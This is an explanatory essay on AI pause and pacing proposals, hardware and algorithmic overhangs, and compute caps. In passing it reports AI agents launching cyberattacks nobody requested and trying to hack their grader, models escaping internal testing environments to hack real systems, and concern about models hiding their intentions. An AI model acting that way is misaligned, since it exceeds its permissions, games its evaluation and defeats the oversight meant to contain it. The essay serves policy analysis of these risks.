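# Would halting AI development backfire, and what could a halt teach?

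## What a halt to AI development would stop

A halt to AI development is a deliberate stop to some of the work companies do to build more capable AI. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when an open letter asked developers to pause their largest projects for six months. By autumn 2026, the heads of some leading AI companies were arguing for slower progress, though not a general stop. Proposals range from a single company delaying one project for six weeks to the world's governments banning an entire class of system until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

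Critics expect a halt to backfire. They argue that chips and better training methods would accumulate during the halt, so capability would leap when it ended. They also expect the lead to pass to developers who care less about safety and keep going. And researchers could no longer build and study powerful AI, which these critics consider the only way to learn how to make it safe. By contrast, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1977 that people can learn what a technology already in use does to them by taking it away for a while.

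To judge these claims, readers need to know which part of the work would stop, and for that they need some understanding of how companies make an AI model.

### From research to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that build them. Each model's core is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a question or computer code, into an output. A computer, not an engineer, finds the weights by trial and correction, in a process called training.

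Work on a new model starts with research, in which staff test ideas about the model's structure, data and training method on small models, where a failed experiment uses little computing power. They keep the ideas that seem likely to work at full size. The large training run, called pretraining, comes next. The model receives a passage of text and predicts what follows, and the computer adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. Over trillions of word fragments, the model acquires a broad command of language, facts and programming. The run can occupy a large share of a company's chips for weeks or months.

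After pretraining, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, and further training turns it into a useful one. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a program runs. The developer also tests the model, sometimes with outside evaluators, to find out what it can do, such as help someone make a weapon, and how it behaves when it has a chance to cheat. The company's staff usually use the model before the public does. Finally, the company releases the model, either through an online service that it can switch off or by publishing the weights, which anyone can then copy, so they can't be recalled.

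Use by staff matters here because much of it is AI research. When a model helps design, program and test its successor, which can then do the same for the next model, the process is called recursive self-improvement. In its full form, it needs no human help. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), models cannot yet build their successors on their own, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

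Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them one piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of weights and D the number of word fragments in the training data. Take a model with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion fragments of text (round figures, not those of any actual model). The run needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A single chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need some 1,900 years for it; ten thousand such chips need about 69 days. Nobody hides ten thousand advanced chips easily, which is why a treaty might set its limit in FLOP and send inspectors to count hardware.

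Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also includes adherence to human values and ethics. Alignment is separate from capability, and a model can have a great deal of one and little of the other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a swarm of OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) that launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm that is no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

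### The four choices

Anyone who proposes a halt has to settle what stops, who stops, for how long, and what must happen before the work resumes.

A limited halt would stop only the largest training runs, while smaller runs, research, release and use continued. A halt to all capability research would go much further and be harder to police, because a researcher with a good idea and a modest number of chips leaves little trace. A halt to release would still let developers train new models and use them in-house. A halt to use would be the most intrusive for the public, because it would affect people who already rely on a system. Taking such a system out of use, temporarily or permanently, is called a withdrawal.

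A halt is unilateral if a company or country stops whether or not others do, and conditional if its conduct depends on theirs. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes a conditional halt that Anthropic floated in June 2026: a worldwide mechanism to slow or even pause development, which could work only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. Such an offer requires nothing of the company until others accept it, and Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine. A condition can also release a company from its commitment. Under a proposal in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a company would work out how fast it can safely advance and promise to go no faster, unless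 keeping the promise would leave it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

A pause is a halt with an intended end, which may be a date, a restart condition (something that people must show or do before the work resumes), or both. A pause with only an end date can expire with nothing accomplished. A restart condition that nobody can satisfy turns a pause into a ban. It also matters who judges whether the condition is met, because a developer and a regulator would interpret "until the model is safe" differently.

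### Bans and pauses

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Policymakers would set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, and settle who is liable when AI does harm. The letter expressly did not call for a pause on AI development in general, and research would turn to making existing systems more accurate,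 transparent and reliable.

The letter specifies a minimum length but is rather vague about the rest. A lab could interpret "more powerful" in terms of training compute or test scores. It could also reasonably ask whether it could resume after six months if the protocols were still unfinished.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further, with a one-sentence call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, the usual name for AI that far outdoes people at almost every intellectual task. The prohibition has no set end date and would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Both conditions are demanding, and people could disagree about whether they have been met.

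*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts the terms of such a ban. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation, measured in FLOP, a training run could use. Because the parties would not trust each other, they would track AI chips and verify their use. The agreement would also outlaw research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using current AI applications, so long as these are safe. The halt would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

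### Amodei's two plans for pacing

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei calls for pacing, which is milder than a halt. It would slow the growth of AI capabilities but "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". One of his reasons was the swarm incident. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own next generation. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could have learned too little about alignment from the models.

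His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
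2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

The one step that Anthropic took immediately makes later promises checkable, because an evaluator inside a company can see whether it has slowed down as it claims. That step does not itself stop any AI development. The measures that would slow AI down were all in the other two steps, which gave no numbers.

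Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more critical and asked whether an industry should police itself at all, particularly on the advice of the man whose company was winning the race. Amodei came to agree, at least on the principle. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as writing in November that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company's defection is enough to endanger the public.

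That remark comes from the sequel, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines American legislation based on five principles. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The legislation would also require embedded evaluators. The strongest provision is part of the testing principle. Stanton reports that the government could block internal training and use, as well as commercial release, if the risk to the public was unacceptable, subject to a defined administrative process.

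The remaining two principles deal with speed. One would limit recursive self-improvement, which Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* treats as the biggest question in the debate on pacing. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. The other would moderate the rate of progress across the industry. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes two ways Amodei suggests doing this, either by limiting the computing power that goes into AI research or by blocking the training and deployment of new models that lack matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the blocks because companies could move faster by finishing their safety work, which gives them an incentive to build safer technology.

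Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But the measures he proposes instead are largely narrow halts, so the word "pacing" fits them awkwardly. A law that forbids a training run until the safeguards are ready is a halt with a restart condition. The waiting period is a smaller halt that stops one use of one model until a set date.

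Anthropic also adopted several measures of its own. It postponed pretraining of its next models from November until January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei defending six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

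The 14 days impressed people less. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revises the lower speed to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capability. Six full waits of 14 days would then total 84 days.

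The waiting period may gain less time than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added it to a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The figures depend on the forecasting model, but the same mechanism applies to any halt that leaves a close substitute available.

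OpenAI had itself delayed training in September after a security failure. On the day of Amodei's second essay, its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit, an evolving one on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This would cap capability, but developers could approach the cap at any speed.

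| Proposal | What stops | Who stops | How long | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs | At least six months | Shared safety protocols (implied) |
| Call for a ban, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Indefinite | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Draft international agreement, 2025 | Training above a compute threshold; dangerous research | States in a coalition led by the US and China | Indefinite | Development can proceed without catastrophic risk |
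| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | Nothing outright; capability growth slows | Companies in democracies, then other states if possible | Open | None |
| Legal speed limit, November 2026 | Use of a much stronger new model to improve later ones | Frontier companies | Perhaps 60 to 90 days | The date |
| Legal block, November 2026 | Training or deployment of models without matching safeguards | Frontier companies | As long as the gap lasts | Safeguards catch up |
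| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next models | Anthropic alone | At least six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
| Anthropic's release pause | General release of new frontier models | Anthropic alone | Open | Better misuse classifiers |

### One objection and two halts

According to the headline of Nolan's article, Anthropic is pausing the release of its next model, but the article itself describes a delay in training it. Whether the worry about a sudden leap in capability applies depends on which of the two is being paused.

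During a halt to pretraining, new chips keep arriving and researchers keep finding better methods, so a run that starts in January may have more computing power and better methods than a run in November would have had. The effect is presumably small over six weeks, but it might be very large over several years, and a critic could reasonably reject a long halt to training for that reason alone. A halt to release is different because the model already exists and the company can still train the next one, so no computing power sits unused for lack of permission to train. Customers may notice a bigger improvement when releases resume, but the developer will have had the new model, and been able to test it, the whole time.

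A pause on releases protects against customers who would misuse a model, but it does little about a model that misbehaves inside the company. Johnson reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers escaped from internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. A release pause would not have prevented those escapes, because it allows internal testing to continue.

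## How much computing power would be waiting when a halt ends

If governments banned training runs larger than today's largest, factories would still make chips, each generation of chips would do more arithmetic per dollar than the last, and data centers would fill up with them. When the ban ended some years later, a developer could start a run many times larger than any before it without waiting for new hardware. The resulting model might be far more capable than its predecessor, and nobody would have built or studied the models in between. Critics of a halt call this accumulated computing power a hardware overhang.

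In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman defines an overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and had permission. One can express its size as the factor by which the labs could scale up training compute.

A jump is worse than the same growth spread out because it leaves people less time to learn from the stronger models. Stein-Perlman compares two years of steady progress with two years of no progress followed by the same amount all at once. Both paths reach the same level on the same day, but only the first gives researchers two years with increasingly powerful models instead of the old ones, and gives governments, standard-setters and auditors time to adjust. He argues that time is most valuable near the end, when the models most resemble the dangerous ones and people have a clearer idea of what they are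 dealing with. The OpenAI swarm's cyberattacks did little damage, and developers can learn from them. A jump raises the chance that a fault of that kind first appears in a much stronger system.

People who favor restraint worry about this too. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) wants humanity to build the ability to slow AI down, but lists overhangs among the ways restraint could do more harm than good. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, worries more that restraint would concentrate power or let authoritarian states gain ground.

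### The arithmetic

If usable computing power grows by a factor of g each year, there will be g^T times as much at the end of a T-year halt as at the beginning. Most of the disagreement is about the value of g.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, publishes several growth rates that could serve as g. According to its *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, so g is 1.49 for a developer whose budget stays fixed. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fastest, five-fold a year since 2020, because developers have also spent more and trained for longer.

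The 2.5 is the yearly growth factor for sales of new chips, whereas an overhang consists of the total stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts that stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, so sales in 2025 were about 13 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.) If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and no chips wear out, the stock will reach about 53 million at the end of 2026 and 870 million three years later, which is 16 times as much. Over those three years the stock grows at nearly the same rate as sales, so 2.5 is close enough for both.

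In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimated that total capacity had grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That period includes 2023, when chip sales surged after the release of ChatGPT.

| What sets the size of the first run | Growth per year | After six months | After three years | Part of the halt made up at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old budget, spent on better chips | 1.49× | 1.2× | 3.3× | 25% |
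| The old share of the world's chips | 2.5× | 1.6× | 16× | 57% |
| The same share, at Emberson's rate | 3.3× | 1.8× | 36× | 74% |
| The old trend in the largest runs | 5× | 2.2× | 125× | 100% |

The last column compares the jump with what would have happened without a halt. If the largest run normally grows by a factor G each year, a jump of g^T is worth

T × log g / log G

years of normal growth. Take g = 2.5 and G = 5. After a three-year halt the first run is 16 times as large as the last one before it, which amounts to 1.7 years of growth in one step. The unhalted trend would have reached 125 times, so the developer is still 1.3 years behind. A six-month halt gives back about three and a half months and leaves a delay of two and a half. For the six weeks by which Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining, the same growth rate yields an overhang of 11%.

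So on the middle estimate, a halt produces a jump and a delay in roughly equal parts. Critics who mention only the sixteen-fold jump and supporters who count all three years as gained each leave out about half of the effect.

The imaginary model from the previous section has 200 billion weights and is trained on 20 trillion fragments of text. With 16 times the compute, a developer could quadruple both, to 800 billion weights and 80 trillion fragments. The chips would be available when the halt ended, but the developer would still have to find the additional text.

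Any of these rates could change. Chip sales grew about six-fold a year in 2023 but have grown 2.5-fold a year since, so the rate can more than halve within the length of a three-year halt. The five-fold growth of the largest runs may not last either. For runs to grow 125-fold while the world's chips grow 16-fold, each run has to use eight times as large a share of those chips, or use them for longer. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading companies that hold a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. Within five years they would be using about 80% of it. They could then keep quadrupling only if the world more than doubled its spending on AI chips and data centers every year, and that spending is already approaching a trillion dollars annually. If growth would have slowed even without a halt, a long halt sets progress back less than the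 table suggests, and the first run afterward is closer to what development would otherwise have reached.

### Back on the old curve, or behind it

We can calculate the number of chips, but that does not settle whether developers could use them to build a proportionally better AI model. Stein-Perlman describes two simplified models of what happens after a halt. In the catch-up model, factors that a halt does not affect drive an underlying curve of progress, and a lab returns to that curve as soon as it is allowed to train again. In the resume model, the lab picks up where it left off and advances at its old rate, so a three-year halt leaves it permanently three years behind. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but says he does not know where.

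One way to choose between them is to imagine a lab in 2018 with enough chips to train a model the size of GPT-4. If the result would have been nearly as good as the GPT-4 released in 2023, compute was the main thing missing, and the catch-up model is close to the truth. If it would have been much worse, developers needed the years in between.

Money is the most obvious limit. According to Epoch AI, training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, which comes to about 43-fold over three years. A developer that wanted to return to that trend immediately after a three-year halt would have to increase its spending 43-fold in one step, on a larger run than anyone had tried. Sales of existing models could pay for part of it. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But much of that demand was for better models, which developers couldn't keep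 supplying during a halt.

If construction continued during a halt, electric power and buildings would limit computing power less than one might expect. A data center that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, takes around two years to build, so a company could plan and finish one during a three-year halt. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If companies canceled such projects when the halt began, they would need about two years to build them after it ended, so computing power would not jump suddenly.

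A lab that jumps straight to a much larger run also lacks experience of intermediate scales. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10²⁸ operations to go better if the lab did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though he cannot say how much better. A very large run can fail in ways that a smaller one doesn't, and engineers discover many of them only by trying. At five-fold growth a year, developers normally take about 17 months to scale up by a factor of ten. A sixteen-fold jump skips little more than one factor of ten and looks manageable, but a 125-fold jump skips two, and developers would need a good deal of luck to catch up as the catch-up model assumes.

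Progress in AI also leads to further progress. Better models speed up research, bring in revenue and investment, attract talented staff and produce useful data. A halt interrupts all of these, which makes full catch-up even less plausible. The effect on research has presumably grown since Stein-Perlman wrote, because models now do much of the work on their successors.

How developers use their chips today also suggests that the first training run after a halt might be much smaller than the hardware would allow. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and development and half to serve its users. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments, not final training runs. OpenAI could therefore multiply the size of its largest run now, without a halt or new chips, by taking capacity from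 its experiments and customers. It has not done so, presumably because it values those uses more. A developer would face the same choice after a halt, though competition would push it towards a larger run, since every rival would have the same chance to leap ahead on the same day.

Given these limits, compute seems more likely to jump three-fold to sixteen-fold after a three-year halt than to return to the old trend. That is still a large step by the industry's standards, equal to nine to 20 months of ordinary growth.

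Historical precedents do little to narrow the range. A good precedent would be a technology with an input comparable to training compute that grew steadily until an outside event stopped people from using more of it. Stein-Perlman doubts that one exists. Nuclear power doesn't fit, for example, because a country that stops building reactors does not accumulate finished ones that it can switch on together later. AI chips are unusual because people have other reasons to buy them, even during a halt.

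### What a delay is worth after a jump

Even in the critics' worst case, where capability returns to its old curve the moment a halt ends, the halt delays any dangerous system that would have arrived during it. Suppose governments impose a three-year halt on everyone. If a dangerous system was one year away, it arrives in year three and the world gains two years. If it was five years away, the halt gains no time and removes three years of contact with intermediate models. The overhang objection is therefore strongest for those who think danger is distant.

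The speed of catching up also matters, because a jump does harm by shortening the final stretch, when models pass from fairly safe to dangerous and researchers can learn the most from them. If that stretch would have lasted ten years, compressing it into one is a serious loss. If it would have lasted only a year or two, because AI was already accelerating its own development, then a developer that needs a year to plan, train, correct and test its first large model after the halt shortens it very little. It is hard to believe both that AI will soon pass through the dangerous levels in months and that a halt would deprive researchers of a long, calm period of study at those levels.

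A jump also requires the halt to end abruptly. If a limit on training compute stays in force and nobody can evade it, the chips that labs could have used don't matter. Stein-Perlman lists several ways a limit might end suddenly: its end date passes, its restart condition is met, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a rival country's success causes alarm. The last is probably the most dangerous, because a government afraid of falling behind will want its developers to use everything they have.

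### Would factories keep making the chips?

The 16-fold estimate assumes that companies keep buying as many chips as they would have without a halt. But a halt to training might reduce chip sales, so less computing power would be waiting when the halt ends.

A halt's direct effect on demand for compute would be small. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If all five divide their compute roughly as OpenAI did, about half of their share goes to research and development, and less than half of that to final training runs. Halting those runs would then remove less than an eighth of total demand, which a market growing 2.5-fold a year would make up in under two months. Even halting all of the five labs' research and development would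 remove only about a quarter, or some four months of growth. These upper bounds are crude because they apply one company's figures to the other four, but only a large error would change the conclusion.

Other customers would probably take the chips. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, appears to be growing much faster than supply. The hourly price of using an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. When buyers are waiting in line, demand can fall somewhat without affecting chip factories.

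This also means the chips in the overhang would be busy running models that answer questions and write software, not sitting idle. A developer that wanted them for training would have to take them away from paying customers or outbid those customers.

Chips that run existing models also add to the danger, because they could run many copies of a new one. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts essay points out that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips, while a copy of the finished model can run on about eight. The same 10,000 chips could thus run more than a thousand copies. The reader also gives a rule of thumb: tripling a model's size multiplies the compute needed to train it by nine, but the compute needed to run it only by three. By that rule, a developer with 16 times the compute after the three-year halt could train a model four times as large, and each copy would need four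 times as many chips. Since the world would have 16 times as many chips, it could run four times as many copies as before, each of them more capable. If those copies can do AI research, the first jump in capability may quickly lead to a second.

The effect of expectations is harder to quantify. Companies buy chips partly to run the better models they expect, and a long halt would remove that reason. The data centers also depend increasingly on outside funding. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track in June 2026 to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. A company in that position needs savings or loans to keep building, and lenders can decide to stop lending.

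### The fear that development never resumes

Some critics do expect a halt to reduce investment, and they fear that progress afterwards would be slow rather than sudden. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) attributes progress in AI to Moore's law, the long-run tendency of chips to become more powerful for their price, and to growing investment. Investment drives progress faster but depends on momentum, interest rates and market sentiment. wolajacy argues that a pause would break the momentum and scare the markets, probably causing an "AI winter", a period in which money and interest leave the field, with only Moore's law left to drive progress. wolajacy therefore favors going ahead now, on the view that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk to humanity's existence.

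The cash figures somewhat support the claim that investment is fragile, but the shortage of chips counts against it. A collapse in investment would also be less complete than the word "winter" suggests. AI chips generally last for several years, so tens of millions of them would still be in data centers, and people would still be paying to use the models on them. Those chips would wear out only if the halt were long.

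In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett worries more about law than about markets. He put the chance at between 10% and 50% that society will impose restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end date. A government might ban development outright, regulate it so strictly that it becomes impossible in practice, or extend a temporary measure. Barnett thinks strict regulation has more or less stopped the development of nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has been flat since about 1990. In Germany, a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, declared after the Fukushima accident in 2011, became part of a plan to close all of its nuclear plants.

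Barnett expects a halt on AI to be extended by default because of the condition for restarting. If developers must prove that a system is safe, and the main worry is that it may hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely, six months will not be enough, and decades might not be either. Other groups, such as workers who fear for their jobs, could also defend the halt for their own reasons.

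A ten-year delay would matter to someone with a disease that AI might help to cure, and Barnett counts such delayed benefits among the drawbacks of a halt. He also doubts that a halt could last more than a few decades without something like a global police state. If an international ban made computing hardware eleven times as expensive, he estimates, continued technical progress might cancel the increase within a decade. At the 49% annual improvement that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, it would take six years, although a ban severe enough to raise prices that much would surely slow the improvement too. As chips improved, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of them. A ban that becomes steadily harder to enforce is likely to end through evasion, which weakens the claim that a halt might never end.

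Katja Grace, a founder of AI Impacts, thinks there is little risk that AI development would stay halted for an extremely long time, and she finds the fear of it rather baffling. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), published three weeks before wolajacy's post, she compares those who worry about this to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She writes that forever is a long time and that people are unlikely to forget about a technology if it is so valuable. She also finds the worry arrogant because it treats the present generation as much more capable of acting than any later one.

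Grace's reply works well against wolajacy. Investors who abandon AI in a panic can return when it looks profitable, and the knowledge of how to train large models would survive in publications and in people's heads. The reply is weaker against Barnett, because German voters still knew about nuclear power but had a law against it, which opponents of nuclear power had reasons to keep. Grace and Barnett also have different lengths of time in mind. A twelve-year halt would confirm Barnett's fear without contradicting Grace's claim about an "extremely long time", and whether twelve years is a disaster depends on how dangerous one thinks it would have been to go ahead.

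### Can both fears be right?

The fear that investment will collapse and the fear of an overhang rest on opposite predictions about g. If a halt drives investors away and only the improvement in chips remains, g is at most about 1.49, and a three-year halt produces a 3.3-fold jump. That is nine months of ordinary growth, and even that assumes somebody still has the old budget to spend. If instead the world's stock of chips grows 16-fold during the halt, investors have not gone away. A critic can assign some probability to each outcome, but cannot count both in full against the same halt.

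A halt that governments keep extending is different, because chips can accumulate during it. Demand from users keeps the factories busy while the law forbids larger training runs. Barnett observes that the dangers of an endless halt and a sudden jump then reinforce each other, because the longer the halt lasts, the larger the foreseeable jump, and the more reluctant a government will be to permit it. But a halt that never ends produces no jump unless someone evades the ban, so anyone who gives an endless halt a 30% chance has only 70% left for all the ways it might end, some of them gradual.

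The design of the restart can reduce both risks. Stein-Perlman advises governments to decide in advance what will follow a limit on compute, and prefers safety audits of training runs, or a limit that rises gradually, to one that simply expires. If the limit rises five-fold a year after a three-year halt, while the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the largest run would take about four years to regain its former share of the world's chips. With a ten-fold rise each year it would take about two, but the largest run would be growing about 1.4 times as fast as it did before the halt.

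## Whether algorithms keep improving while training is stopped

After a three-year halt to large training runs, developers might have 16 times as many chips, along with three years of research that nobody has tried at full scale. These untried methods, called an algorithmic overhang, would multiply the gains from the extra chips. Better methods can also weaken a halt before it ends if the law still permits small runs, because each improvement lets developers train a more capable model within the size limit.

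### How a fixed cap loosens

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If last year's model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to reach a certain score and this year's takes 3 × 10²⁴, efficiency has tripled. The gain may come from improvements to the network's structure, the procedure that adjusts its weights, or the training data.

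Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated from hundreds of past models that the compute requirement halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) sets that figure beside two others, of three-fold and four-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two-fold to six-fold, and Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates as high as 60-fold. (Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Matthew Barnett who fears that a halt might never end.)

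Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, with today's efficiency set at 1. Suppose a government caps training runs at 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, the size of the imaginary run in the first section, and efficiency triples each year. After two years it stands at 9, so a run that obeys the cap has an effective compute of

9 × 2.4 × 10²⁵ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶

With today's methods, a developer would have to exceed the cap nine-fold to get the same model.

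To keep capability where it is, the government would have to lower the cap to about 2.7 × 10²⁴ by then. The original run used 10,000 chips for 69 days. The smaller run would need about 1,100 of the same chips for the same time, and after six years of such progress, 14 would be enough. Better algorithms, like better chips, would shrink the clusters that inspectors have to find. Barnett thinks that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

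A cap on training compute loosens as algorithms improve, but it still slows development. Without a cap, training compute grows five-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency three-fold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. A cap leaves only the three-fold growth from efficiency. On a log scale, progress then runs at log 3 / log 15, or 41%, of its usual speed, so two years under the cap bring about ten months of normal progress.

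A complete stop to training would leave a larger overhang than a cap, but a cap would allow some progress during the halt. After three years without any training, developers would have methods 27 times as efficient and 16 times as many chips. Effective compute would then jump 432-fold, equal to 2.2 years of normal growth. Under a cap, developers would use new methods as they found them, so only the 16-fold increase in chips would remain when the cap was lifted, equal to about one year of growth in effective compute.

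### Cheap to discover, expensive to exploit

All of this assumes that researchers keep tripling efficiency while large runs are illegal. They find better methods through experiments, which also use compute. If those experiments have to be very large, a ban on large runs will also slow algorithmic progress.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) listed 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two well-documented models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in all the training runs of the original paper and noted the hardware. The training runs in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. One chip from the imaginary run could repeat that work in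 28 hours. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no training compute because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic.

Researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 if they had never been allowed more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. They could also have developed about half with a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun works within the second, stricter limit. Entrants train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight H100s as fast as they can, and they set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026.

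However, published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later trials confirming that a method works in large models. I expect those trials to matter most to a developer, who is unlikely to risk a frontier run on a method that has worked for only 28 hours. Barnett's list also lacks any methods that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have kept secret. The compute used to develop new methods had been growing 2.5-fold a year, and if that trend continued, a typical method would take 10²⁴ operations by 2028. But researchers short of compute would use it more carefully.

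In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined how much new methods improve efficiency. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed improvements from a small Transformer, one at a time and then together, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well. Even after including other papers' estimates for improvements they could not test, they accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

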